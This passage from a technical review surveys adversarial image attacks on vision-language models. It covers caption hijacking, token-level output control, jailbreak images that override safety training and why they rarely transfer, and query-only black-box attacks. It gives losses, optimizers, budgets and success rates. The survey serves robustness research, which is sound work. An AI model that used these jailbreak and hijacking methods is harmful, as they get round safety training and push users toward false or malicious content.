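The experiment shows that fooling the classifier isn't enough to control the captioner, but this has a simpler explanation than the number of possible captions. The recurrent network receives a vector from a hidden layer of the classifier, not the classifier's labels, and an attack can change the final label without bringing that vector close to the one a picture of broccoli would produce. Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) made this point in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* and attacked the hidden layer instead. They trained a network to produce perturbations that gave one photograph nearly the same hidden-layer vector as another. The captioner then tended to describe the second photograph, although the attack had used no information about the language part. They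 report much higher success rates than for attacks on the classification layer.

The argument about endless labels is also weaker than it sounds, because the Show-and-Fool loss breaks the caption into one ordinary classification per word. Satisfying all of them with a single image is harder than satisfying one, but the attack did so in 95.8% of cases with nearly invisible changes, so it can't have been very hard for this network. The argument about paraphrases is stronger, mainly because paraphrases make success harder to define.

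### The attack on OpenFlamingo

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023), Schlarmann and Hein attacked the captions generated by a much larger model, OpenFlamingo-9B, which joins a CLIP encoder to the language model MPT-7B. Extra layers inside the language model look up the image vectors as it generates text, whereas LLaVA puts the image vectors in the same sequence as the words.

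Schlarmann and Hein considered an honest user who finds a picture online and asks a model about it, unaware that a third party has altered it. The model might then repeat false news or send the user to a malicious website. The perturbation has to be very small so that the user doesn't notice it, so Schlarmann and Hein used budgets of only 1/255 and 4/255. An attacker who makes a jailbreak image for personal use doesn't need to hide the perturbation. Schlarmann and Hein assumed that the attacker has full access to the model's weights.

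Schlarmann and Hein chose Auto-PGD as the optimizer, which Croce and Hein had designed because ordinary PGD is sensitive to its step size. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and shortens them automatically. It also uses momentum, so each update combines three-quarters of the new step with one-quarter of the previous move. In a run of 500 steps, it checks its progress after steps 110, 205, 285, 350, 400, 435, 465 and 495. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check improved the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each cut, it restarts from the best image found so far. Croce and Hein normally begin with a step of twice the budget, but Schlarmann and Hein found that a first step equal to the budget worked better on OpenFlamingo.

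The untargeted attack made one correct caption or answer improbable. Schlarmann and Hein measured captions with CIDEr, a score that rewards overlap with human captions and can exceed 100. On COCO, 500 steps of the attack reduced the model's score from 84.0 to 9.6 at a budget of 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. The score at 4/255 was lower than that of human captions shuffled among the wrong photographs, which was about 3. At 1/255 the model usually wrote a fluent description of some other scene, such as a kitten in place of a line of elephants. At 4/255 some outputs were no longer fluent, and one caption just repeated "spider web".

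The same method worked on questions about images. Accuracy on OK-VQA, whose questions also require outside knowledge, fell from 34.7% to 1.9% at 1/255. On VizWiz, which consists of photographs and questions from blind people, it fell from 17.9% to 3.1%. The scores were already low before the attack, as one would expect of an open model from 2023.

The success of targeted attacks depended much more on the sentence. With 500 steps at 1/255, the model's output contained "Please reset your password" for 51.7% of photographs. The longer sentence "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" appeared for 4.0%. At 4/255, the rates rose to 100% and 83.8%.

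OpenFlamingo can also take a few captioned example images before the image it is asked to caption. Correct examples did little to protect it. When the attacker could also alter the examples, the success rate for the password sentence at 1/255 rose to 86.0%.

The number of steps also mattered. In a smaller test at 1/255, ten steps of an untargeted attack halved the caption score, but no targeted attack succeeded in that many. Targeted attacks succeeded 56% of the time after 500 steps and 83% after 5,000, so the 500-step figures understate what an attacker could have achieved with more steps.

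| | Show-and-Fool (2017) | Attack on OpenFlamingo (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Show-and-Tell: Inception-v3 and a recurrent network | OpenFlamingo-9B: CLIP encoder and MPT-7B |
| Loss | margin between each target word and its best rival; log-probability as an alternative | log-probability of the target or correct text |
| Optimizer | Adam, 1,000 steps | Auto-PGD, mostly 500 steps |
| Budget | no fixed limit; the attack minimizes the total squared change | 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel value |
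| Target | the model's own caption for another photograph | a sentence of the attacker's choice |
| Test of success | output identical to the target | output contains the target |
| Targeted result | 95.8%, with a typical change of half a level | 51.7% and 4.0% at 1/255; 100% and 83.8% at 4/255 |

The table does not show that the larger model was harder to fool, because the two attacks aimed for different kinds of sentences. Show-and-Fool only targeted captions that the small network already produced for ordinary photographs, whereas OpenFlamingo was made to output a warning about passwords for an image of a herd of horses. The small network probably could not have produced that warning, since Chen and colleagues note that it can only output captions like those in its training data. The larger model can produce a wider range of sentences, which gives an attacker more outputs to choose from.

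### Questions about other parts of the picture

In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) tested whether a perturbation that ruins an image's caption also ruins every other answer about the image. They used LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, with language models of 11 to 13 billion parameters. They computed the perturbation using only the image encoder and its paired text encoder, making the image's encoding less similar to that of a correct text such as "a photo of a sheep".

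PGD damaged captions much more than answers to questions. Cui and colleagues had each model describe a photograph and checked whether the closest caption in the whole test set belonged to that photograph. PGD at 8/255 reduced the share of correct matches from 37.8% to 1.9% for InstructBLIP and from 36.6% to 13.1% for LLaVA. LLaVA's accuracy in answering questions fell from 78.4% to 64.4% on VQA v2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, and from 71.6% to 68.8% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures.

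Cui and colleagues suggest that the models stay accurate on questions that aren't about what the attack targeted. LLaVA could still tell whether an attacked photograph of a plane was taken at sunset, but it got the plane's colour wrong. Accuracy fell most on questions beginning with "what", which asked about the main object and its properties, and least on those beginning with words like "is" or "has". This fits their explanation, but a model can get many yes-or-no questions right by guessing. They also acknowledge that many ScienceQA questions can be answered from the text alone.

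Their second suggestion was that extra text in the prompt helps. When they added a sentence describing the correct object, LLaVA's accuracy at naming the main object under attack rose from 48.3% to 73.6%. But with that sentence, BLIP-2 scored 98.4% under the strongest version of one attack, slightly better than on clean images, presumably because it was reading the answer from the prompt and ignoring the picture. A fairer version of the test asked about 20 possible objects in turn, each with its own description, and took the model's most confident answer. LLaVA then scored 65.3%, still above the original 48.3%, but this method requires a known list of possible objects.

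In these tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack cut the CLIP encoder's accuracy at matching photographs with captions from 63.3% to 13.9%, but LLaVA's own captions got surprisingly little worse. This is probably because Cui and colleagues set κ, the margin in the attack's loss, to zero. The attack therefore stopped widening the gap once a wrong caption scored slightly higher than the correct one, and most of the information about the scene may have survived in the encoder's other vectors.

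### Attacking the encoder without labels

Later work suggests that much of this robustness came from the narrow aim of the attack. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, also attacked only the encoder, but without any caption, label or question. Besides the patch vectors that LLaVA's language model receives, CLIP's encoder produces one summary vector, which CLIP compares with captions. VEAttack uses PGD to turn the patch vectors away from their original directions:

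maximize −cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where f(x) stands for the patch vectors of image x.

Mei and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The choice of which vectors to attack made a large difference. For the smaller LLaVA at 2/255, an attack on the summary vector reduced the COCO caption score from 115.5 to 40.9, while VEAttack reduced it to 10.8. VEAttack at 4/255 lowered the score by an average of 94.5% across the three models.

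VEAttack also impaired question answering, cutting the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's accuracy on VQA v2 from 75.6% to 41.5% with a budget of only 2/255. Cui and colleagues had reduced the same model's accuracy to 64.4% with four times that budget. They used 20 steps rather than VEAttack's 100, but VEAttack isn't very sensitive to the number of steps, so its broader aim is probably the main reason for the difference.

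Answers to questions were still more robust to attack than captions. Mei and colleagues attribute this to attention, the weights that determine how much each output token draws on each part of the input. The average weight on image tokens was 0.10 for captions and 0.08 for questions. That gap is small compared with the difference in robustness, and it seems at least as important that the answer can sometimes be guessed from the question.

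They also offer a proof that the perturbation must reach the language model. If the connector is a single matrix W, a change of size Δ in the patch vectors produces a change of at least σ·Δ after the connector, where σ is the smallest singular value of W (the smallest factor by which W can stretch a vector). As long as σ is above zero, the connector can't cancel the perturbation completely. The experiments are better evidence than this proof, because the bound may be very small and a changed vector doesn't guarantee a changed answer.

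VEAttack's practical advantage, like that of other encoder-only attacks, is that it takes less computation. Mei and colleagues found that white-box perturbations made for captioning did little harm to question answering, and vice versa, so a white-box attacker has to compute new perturbations for each task. On the full COCO test, a white-box combination of several attacks took 41.9 hours and left the smaller LLaVA with a caption score of 3.1. VEAttack at 4/255 took 8.5 hours and left a score of 7.1. The eightfold reduction in time that Mei and colleagues report is for 50 steps at the looser perturbation budget of 8/255.

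How well the perturbations transfer to other models depends heavily on the encoder used to compute them. Even at a size of 16/255, perturbations computed on the ordinary CLIP encoder lowered Qwen-VL's caption score only from 138.5 to 131.2. Perturbations computed on encoders hardened against attack transferred better.

### Controlling the output token by token

An attacker using VEAttack can spoil a model's answer but can't choose what replaces it. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) returned to full white-box access to control the exact output. Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA) maximizes the probability of a chosen sequence of tokens. They tested it on LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL.

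Ordinary PGD had failed to give them precise control of LLaVA, and they blamed its clipping and its lack of memory of past gradients. They replaced it with Adam and wrote each pixel value as

x_adv = lower + sigmoid(z) · (upper − lower),

where lower and upper are the smallest and largest values that the budget allows. The sigmoid function always lies between 0 and 1, so x_adv can never leave the budget. With the limits of 92 and 108 from the earlier example of PGD, z = 0 gives 100 and z = 2 gives about 106.

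This method is very close to the one Show-and-Fool used in 2017. The sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled hyperbolic tangent, and the optimizer is the same. The main difference is that the function now keeps each value within the budget, whereas in 2017 it only kept values within the legal pixel range.

On Phi-3, the attack succeeded 71% of the time without the sigmoid or momentum, 79% with the sigmoid alone, 88% with momentum alone and 96% with both. The complete version also needed a quarter as many steps. The 71% rate suggests that simpler methods can work on these models, but more slowly and less reliably.

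Wang and colleagues' main test combined five prompts, ten images and ten target outputs. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time across the four models. They describe VMA as the first method to control each output token precisely with an imperceptible perturbation. That seems too strong, since Schlarmann and Hein had already made OpenFlamingo produce whole sentences of their choice at 1/255. The newer work covers more models and many more uses of the same control.

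One use is to make a model deny that an object is in the picture. At 4/255 this worked at least 98.97% of the time on every model, compared with at most 6.69% on unaltered images. Another use is to suppress the token that ends an answer. In more than 70% of attempts, the models then kept writing until they reached 10,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues also made the models refuse harmless requests and, as with other jailbreak images, comply with forbidden ones.

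Some of the success rates overstate the attacks' effect, because GPT-4o judged most of the outputs and its criteria could be loose. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make a model caption an image that the user had asked it to classify. GPT-4o counted 81.4% of Phi-3's answers as successes before the image was altered, so the attack raised the rate by only 16.2 percentage points, to 97.6%.

Wang and colleagues report that the perturbations transfer poorly between models with different architectures, so the attacker needs the weights of the model being attacked. They also report that longer target outputs are harder to produce, as they were on OpenFlamingo.

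## Images that override safety training, and why they seldom carry over to other models

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested whether this training withstands inputs computed to defeat it. The methods then available for finding adversarial text mostly failed against a model with safety training, but an ordinary gradient attack on an image succeeded every time.

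### Searching over words and over pixels

In the text tests, the attacker could add up to 30 tokens to a harmless conversation, only within the user's messages, and had to make the model output a chosen toxic phrase. The task is harder because chat software adds a marker after each message to signal the model's turn, so the attacker's tokens never come directly before the answer. Carlini and colleagues tried two published search methods, ARCA and GBDA. Against Vicuna, an open chat model trained to avoid toxic output, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%. Against GPT-2, an older model without safety training, ARCA reached 84%.

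The failure of ARCA and GBDA against Vicuna is weak evidence that Vicuna was safe, because both search methods also failed on most problems known to have a solution. To create each problem, Carlini and colleagues fed GPT-2 up to a million short token sequences and picked an output token that very few of them produced. Each method then had to find any sequence that produced that token. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%.

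Text is harder to search than images because an attacker has to replace whole tokens. When a pixel value rises by one level, the loss changes by about as much as the gradient predicts. For text, the gradient gives a direction in which to shift a token's embedding, but the shifted embedding almost never matches another token in the vocabulary. The attacker has to switch to a different token, whose embedding is often so far away that the gradient's prediction is unreliable.

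Carlini and colleagues started the image attack from random noise and ran PGD for up to 500 steps, using the log-probability of a toxic phrase as the loss. They targeted only the start of the answer, because a model that begins with harmful text usually continues in the same way. The attack succeeded in every attempt on four open models: LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. Although the perturbations had no practical limit, they were small, with an average length of 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times as vulnerable as the rest, but these averages give a factor of three to five.

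The test of success was crude, since the output only had to contain the toxic phrase somewhere. In a few of the text experiments, Vicuna's output included the phrase and then a retraction. This hardly affects the comparison, because the loose test should have helped the text searches too.

An image reaches the language model as vectors that need not match any token. Since such vectors could override safety training, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that ordinary tokens could too, with a better search method. The following month, Zou and colleagues published one called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It adds a string of tokens to the request and improves the string by repeated substitution. At each step, the gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement would help. GCG samples candidates from the most promising replacements, runs the model on each resulting string,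 and keeps the best one. The gradient is only used to narrow the choices, so its errors do less harm. GCG takes more computation than PGD, which needs one gradient per step. The version in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) also tests 128 strings at each step.

GCG strings computed on open models sometimes also worked on commercial ones. Gupta and colleagues reported a gain of around 24% across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. Meade and colleagues later disputed how universal these strings are. Even so, their partial success on commercial models made it reasonable to expect that adversarial images, which are much easier to optimize, would also carry over.

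### One image for many requests

Qi, Huang and colleagues showed in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) that a single image can override a model's safety training for many requests. They optimized the image on a small collection of derogatory sentences, but it also made the model comply with harmful requests that went well beyond that collection. The image probably weakened the model's tendency to refuse, rather than only making those sentences more likely. An attacker can reuse such an image with new requests without repeating the computation.

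Qi and colleagues worked with MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. Their images also made the output of other models more toxic. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that this is not a full jailbreak. A model can be abusive without helping the user with a harmful request.

### A search across more than 40 models

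Schaeffer and colleagues looked for images that could override safety training across many vision-language models, as GCG strings had across language models. They used more than 40 open models, including 18 they built for the study. Most belonged to Prismatic, a suite that combines different encoders and language models, so they could check whether images transferred more easily between models that shared a component.

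They optimized each image on pairs of a harmful request and a compliant answer, minimizing

L(image) = −Σₘ Σₙ log pₘ(answerₙ | requestₙ, image),

where m runs over the attacked models and n over the pairs. The images measured 512 by 512 pixels and started as noise or as an ordinary photograph. The smaller sets of pairs had 416 for optimization and 104 for testing, and the largest had 48,000 and 12,000, spread over 51 topics. Claude 3 Opus then rated whether the outputs were both harmful and of practical use to the person asking. Nonsense and evasive answers scored low under this test, and Schaeffer and colleagues compared each finished image with the image it had started from.

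Attacks on 30 models, one at a time, all succeeded within about 500 optimization steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. The images also worked on requests left out of the optimization, but they had almost no effect on models other than the one they were optimized against. This was true whether or not the two models shared an encoder or a language model, and regardless of which set of pairs the attacker used or what the starting image was.

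Attackers often make perturbations transfer better between classifiers by computing them on several models at once. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight vision-language models. For each group, they found an image that jailbroke all eight models, in about as many optimization steps as jailbreaking a single model. The image failed on every model outside its group, even when they optimized it for much longer.

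A further experiment tested transfer between four models similar enough that it should have been easy. All four had started training with the same encoder, language model and random values in the connector. One had trained on a standard set of instructions, and the other three on that set plus extra data. An image computed on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself, so transfer was only partial even between near-copies.

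An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data also became less and less effective as the model trained further on the same data. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% the model scored without an attack.

Transfer failed completely in one case that looks just as favourable. Some developers, including LLaVA's, train the connector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train the two together from the start. An image computed on a model trained the second way had no effect on a model trained the first way, although both had started out identical. Training the connector alone first gives the later joint training a different starting point. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends heavily on how image vectors enter the language model.

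Attacking several near-copies of the target worked best. Two copies worked better than one, and an image made using eight brought the target's score close to the maximum. The exception was again the model whose connector had first been trained alone, which resisted even the attack using eight copies. An outside attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model, but a company that releases many slightly different versions of one open model could unintentionally provide them.

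Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the images seldom transfer because the optimizer has too many to choose from. A GCG string of 20 tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 160,000, has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible values. One of their images has 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. An optimizer can easily find one that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or of eight, which would explain why eight models were no harder to attack than one. This can't be the whole explanation, because a photograph can also be perturbed in an enormous number of ways, and those perturbations often transfer between classifiers.

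Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not shown transfer to be impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they thought that better constraints on the image might change the result.

### Inputs and representations

Gupta and colleagues, including two members of the same team, proposed a different explanation. An attacker can change a model's input or its internal representation of that input, which consists of the vectors the model computes while processing it. They argue that attacks on the input can transfer because models trained on similar data learn to treat inputs similarly. They expect attacks on the representation to fail on another model unless it arranges its vectors in nearly the same way.

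They begin with two imaginary networks. The first computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x, a list of H numbers, and w holds one weight for each number. The second represents the same input as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and uses the weights Qᵀw. Its output is

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·(QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x),

which is the same as the first network's output for every x. Any perturbation δ of the input therefore does equal damage to both.

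Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector r to the representation. The first network's output rises by w·r, while the second network's rises by

(Qᵀw)·r = w·(Qr).

If r may have a length of at most ε, the best choice against the first network points in the direction of w. This gives r = ε·w/‖w‖ and raises the output by ε‖w‖. If Q is a rotation, the damage to the second network, divided by the damage to the first, is

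R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. The attack carries over fully only if the rotation leaves w where it was.

For a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so R² has an average of 1/H. When H is large, R is close to normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√H. The average absolute value of such a quantity is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives

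average |R| ≈ √(2/(πH)).

The language models of seven to eight billion parameters in Gupta and colleagues' experiments have H = 4,096, so the formula gives √(2/12,868), or about 1.2%. R is negative half of the time, which means the attack moves the second network's output in the wrong direction. Under Gupta and colleagues' bound on larger values, the chance that at least a tenth of the damage carries over, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

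The same contrast appeared in real networks. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Pixel perturbations computed for one classifier worked almost as well on the others, while perturbations of the vectors inside a classifier worked on that classifier but mostly failed on the rest. These internal perturbations had some success on other classifiers only at the earliest layer tested, where the networks had had less chance to diverge.

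The attack on language models used 80 optimized vectors, placed in front of the request where the embeddings of ordinary words would go. Across eight models, vectors optimized on one model seldom worked on another. They did work across 13 versions of one Llama model, made by briefly training it on different data. The internal vectors of those versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. The attack was unstable, and some runs failed even on the model used for optimization, which makes the failures to transfer harder to interpret.

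### Whether an image counts as input

Jailbreak images seldom transfer between models, although the derivation seems to predict that they should, since pixels are inputs too. Gupta and colleagues reply that the real data for a vision-language model is text, and that an image acts more like a disturbance of the model's internal activity, which they compare to a brain implant. On this view, the encoder and connector let the attacker write vectors into the language model, and each model processes those vectors differently.

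They supported this with two experiments on Prismatic models. In the first, they used GCG to optimize text strings on pairs of models, then tested the strings on 14 other models without any image. Some strings worked on every test request for a model they had not been optimized on, while others worked on none. Strings seemed to transfer better between models that shared a language model, but sharing an encoder made little or no difference. Text attacks can therefore transfer to these models, although transferred images had failed on models from the same suite.

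In the second experiment, Gupta and colleagues showed the models 100 test images and compared the vectors that each connector produced. No two models' connectors produced similar vectors, but in models that shared a language model, the vectors became similar by the last layer. When they skipped the encoder and connector and directly optimized the vectors entering the language model, the jailbreaks transferred. This suggests that the connector prevents transfer, as Schaeffer and colleagues had suspected. However, the result seems to conflict with the language-model experiment, in which vectors entering at the same place mostly failed to transfer. The difference may be due to how closely the language models are related.

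The reply saves the theory but makes it less predictive. If pixels count as input for a classifier but as representation for a vision-language model, no one can use the derivation to predict which attacks will transfer without first comparing the models' internal vectors. The derivation also assumes that input attacks transfer rather than explaining why, because its two imaginary networks give the same output for every possible input, including adversarial ones. Real models may agree on ordinary photographs but disagree on the strange images that an optimizer produces.

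Perturbations that make a model describe a different picture do transfer to commercial models, and they enter through pixels just as jailbreak images do. Transfer must therefore also depend on what the perturbation has to achieve. A perturbation can change a description by imitating visual features that many encoders have learned to recognize. No ordinary picture switches off refusals, so a jailbreak image probably relies on vectors that have this effect in one particular language model, reached through one specific connector.

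Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some image attacks do transfer, and list how these differ from the attacks that failed. Some put readable meaning into the image. Others produce general toxicity instead of compliance with a request, or aim at one output instead of working for every request. The researchers don't know which of these differences explains the transfer. They also didn't test models that process image and text tokens together from the start, without a separate connector. Rando and colleagues had found poor transfer between models of this kind too, so the connector can't be the only cause of poor transfer.

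### Later reports of transfer

Several teams have since reported jailbreak images that transfer. Their results depend heavily on what counts as success and how often the target model complies without any attack, as a 2024 dispute shows. Niu and colleagues reported that images computed on three versions of MiniGPT-4 also jailbroke LLaVA and other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the study counted any answer that didn't begin with a stock refusal as a success, even nonsense, and gave no figures for the same requests without the attack. The reported success rate for LLaVA, about 25%, was close to what Schaeffer and colleagues saw on their own models without an attack. They also gave LLaVA one of the study's example requests with no image and got nearly the same answer.

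Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, reported how often each model gave an unsafe answer without an attack. They computed each image using three models together and tested it on a fourth. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for the version of their attack that used several target answers.

| Victim | No attack | Image computed on the other three | GCG text string | Image computed on the victim |
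|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9 | 2.1 | 26.6 | 93.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.9 | 5.0 | 23.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4 | 2.1 | 40.1 | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5 | 32.2 | 33.2 | 87.3 |

These figures are more consistent with the earlier failures than with Rahmatullaev and colleagues' interpretation that one image can work across different models. Three of the four victim models stayed within about two percentage points of their normal rate. Only LLaVA, whose safety training Rahmatullaev and colleagues describe as comparatively weak, changed much. The text string did better than the transferred image on every model, by a wide margin on all but LLaVA.

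They scored the answers with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, without giving it the requests. When Rahmatullaev and colleagues compared Llama Guard with a more expensive procedure on another attack, the results differed by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model attacked. LLaVA's rise of about 14 points is only slightly larger than the largest of these differences.

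In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called UltraBreak. They say it is the first attack optimized on a single surrogate model to work across both requests and models. They tested it on six open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude 3 Haiku). On average, it succeeded more often on unseen models than earlier gradient-based attacks did. The image is a visible patch on a blank background, and the optimization discourages fine pixel detail and rewards answers with the intended meaning, whatever their exact wording. This is roughly the kind of constraint that Schaeffer and colleagues had thought might be needed. The three commercial models are small and inexpensive, so success against them is weaker evidence about their makers' strongest systems.

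*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures. They computed images on Qwen3-VL and tried them on two other open models. GPT-6 judged 70.0% of the answers from InternVL3.5 and 78.6% of those from Gemma 3 to be harmful, compared with about 5% for each model without an attack. A lenient judge alone can't explain increases this large, and they show that the transfer failures of 2024 don't extend to every kind of attack.

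In the main transfer tests, however, each of Zhang and colleagues' images had to work for only one request, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues needed one image to work for all of them. Zhang and colleagues also trained small classifiers on each victim model's past responses to predict whether it would refuse an image and whether its answer would be harmful, so theirs isn't a pure transfer attack. Removing either classifier lowered the success rates on the two victims to between 39% and 56%.

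They compared their method with the attack from *FORCE* (2025), which tries to keep the image from relying on features specific to the surrogate, the model used to compute it. The FORCE attack succeeded 66.1% of the time on InternVL3.5 and 74.6% on Gemma 3, which suggests that strong transfer is possible without such classifiers. Both attacks did better on Gemma than on the surrogate. Gemma is probably just easier to jailbreak, since Zhang and colleagues' direct attacks succeeded 98.0% of the time on Gemma and 84.0% on Qwen3-VL.

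Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, both commercial models. FigStep, the attack that prints the request as readable text, reached 17.3% and 19.7%. Zhang and colleagues give no rates for these two models without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to the images. Their averages also cover very different kinds of request. On GPT-5.6, the rate was 59.8% for financial advice and 56.1% for legal opinions, but 20.6% for illegal activity. A model that gives financial advice may break a usage policy, but Schaeffer and colleagues used a much stricter standard, counting an answer as a success only if it was both harmful and useful.

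In a smaller experiment, closer to the conditions of 2024, Zhang and colleagues computed a single image for all requests and tested it on 40 requests not used in the optimization. The image worked for 34 of them on Qwen3-VL and for 22 when they moved it to InternVL3.5. An image made with Qi and colleagues' method worked for only 17, even on the model it was computed for.

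## Attacks that use only the victim's answers

An attacker who can send images to the victim model can estimate its gradient from its answers to slightly changed images, then use that estimate to run ordinary PGD. This attack doesn't rely on a perturbation transferring from another model. The main obstacle is the number of queries it needs.

### Estimating a gradient from two queries

Let f(x) be the loss for image x, and suppose the attacker can learn its value for any image but not its gradient. The attacker draws a random direction u, with one entry per pixel value, and picks a small step h. Near x, the loss is approximately

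f(x + hu) ≈ f(x) + h·(u·∇f) + ½h²c,

f(x − hu) ≈ f(x) − h·(u·∇f) + ½h²c,

where c measures how the loss curves along u. Subtracting the second line from the first removes both f(x) and the curvature term, and dividing by 2h leaves the slope along u:

[ f(x + hu) − f(x − hu) ] / 2h ≈ u·∇f.

Multiplying this slope by u gives an estimate g of the whole gradient. Its entry for pixel value i is

gᵢ ≈ uᵢ²·∇fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ uᵢuⱼ·∇fⱼ.

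If each entry of u is +1 or −1 with equal probability, uᵢ² is always 1 and uᵢuⱼ averages zero. The estimate is therefore correct on average.

For an "image" of two pixel values with the loss f = x₁² + 3x₂, the true gradient at the point (1, 2) is (2, 3). With h = 0.1 and u = (1, 1), the two queries return 7.51 and 6.51, so the slope is 5 and the estimate is (5, 5). With u = (1, −1), they return 6.91 and 7.11, so the slope is −1 and the estimate is (−1, 1). Both estimates are poor, and the second has the wrong sign for the first pixel value, but their average is exactly (2, 3).

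A real image has far more values, and the unwanted terms in the sum grow with their number. With 150,528 values and gradient entries of equal size, the noise in each estimated entry is about 388 times as large as the entry itself. Averaging over 100 directions reduces this to 39 times, so the attacker gets the sign of each entry right only about 51% of the time. This small advantage adds up over all the entries, and in the linear example from the first section, a step based on 100 random directions would move the score by about 1. The true gradient moved it by 47, and random noise moved it by about 0.12.

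### Query attacks on classifiers

In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), some of whom also worked on Show-and-Fool, attacked the Inception-v3 classifier with "zeroth-order" optimization, which uses only a function's values, not its derivatives. They applied the two-point formula to one pixel value at a time. A full gradient for a 299 by 299 image would have taken 536,406 evaluations, so they updated only 128 values per step and optimized a 32 by 32 noise image, which they enlarged to cover the photograph. After at most 1,500 steps, or 384,000 evaluations, the classifier mislabeled 88.9% of the images. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded every time, with changes about a third as large.

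Testing random directions across the whole image took far fewer queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used natural evolution strategies, which estimate how to improve the average score of many noisy copies of an image. When the noise comes in opposite pairs, this amounts to averaging two-point estimates. Their targeted attack on Inception-v3 succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the classifier returned only its top label and that label's score, the median rose to 49,624.

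When the attacker saw only the label, the number of queries rose to 2.7 million. There was no score to compare, so Ilyas and colleagues made a substitute by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the model still gave the target label. They started with a picture that already had the target label and gradually moved it towards the original photograph.

Other decision-based attacks also start from a mislabeled image. In *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), the attacker first searches the line between that image and the original for the point where the label changes. The attacker then queries random points nearby to see which side of the boundary each falls on, and averages the results to get a direction for the next move. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) explains that HopSkipJump uses fewer queries than an earlier attack, OPT, because it only checks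 whether each change brings the boundary closer instead of measuring the distance to the boundary along every random direction.

### AttackVLM

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, brought query attacks to LVLMs. Their attack, AttackVLM, has two stages. The attacker chooses a target sentence t that has nothing to do with the photograph. In the first stage, the attacker perturbs the photograph using a public surrogate such as CLIP or BLIP, with an image encoder f and a text encoder g. One objective matches the image to the text:

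maximize f(x + δ) · g(t).

For the other, an image generator (Stable Diffusion in the main tests) first draws a picture h(t) of the target sentence, and the attacker matches the photograph to that picture:

maximize f(x + δ) · f(h(t)).

Both versions use 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. The second stage works on the victim itself. Let p(x) be the victim's answer when asked what the image contains. The attacker now matches text to text:

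maximize S(x + δ) = g(p(x + δ)) · g(t).

Nobody outside can backpropagate through p, so Zhao and colleagues used random gradient-free estimation:

∇S ≈ (1/Nσ) Σₙ [ S(x + δ + σuₙ) − S(x + δ) ] uₙ.

This is a one-sided version of the two-point estimate. Each step needs one query per direction plus one for the current image, but the curvature term no longer cancels. In the two-pixel example, this version would estimate the slope along (1, 1) as 5.1 instead of 5. With N = 100 directions and eight steps, the attack uses 808 queries per image.

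The five main victims were UniDiffuser, Img2Prompt, BLIP-2, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which have 1.4 to 14.1 billion parameters. The results also include the smaller BLIP. The table shows how similar the victims' answers were to the target sentence, averaged over several CLIP text encoders.

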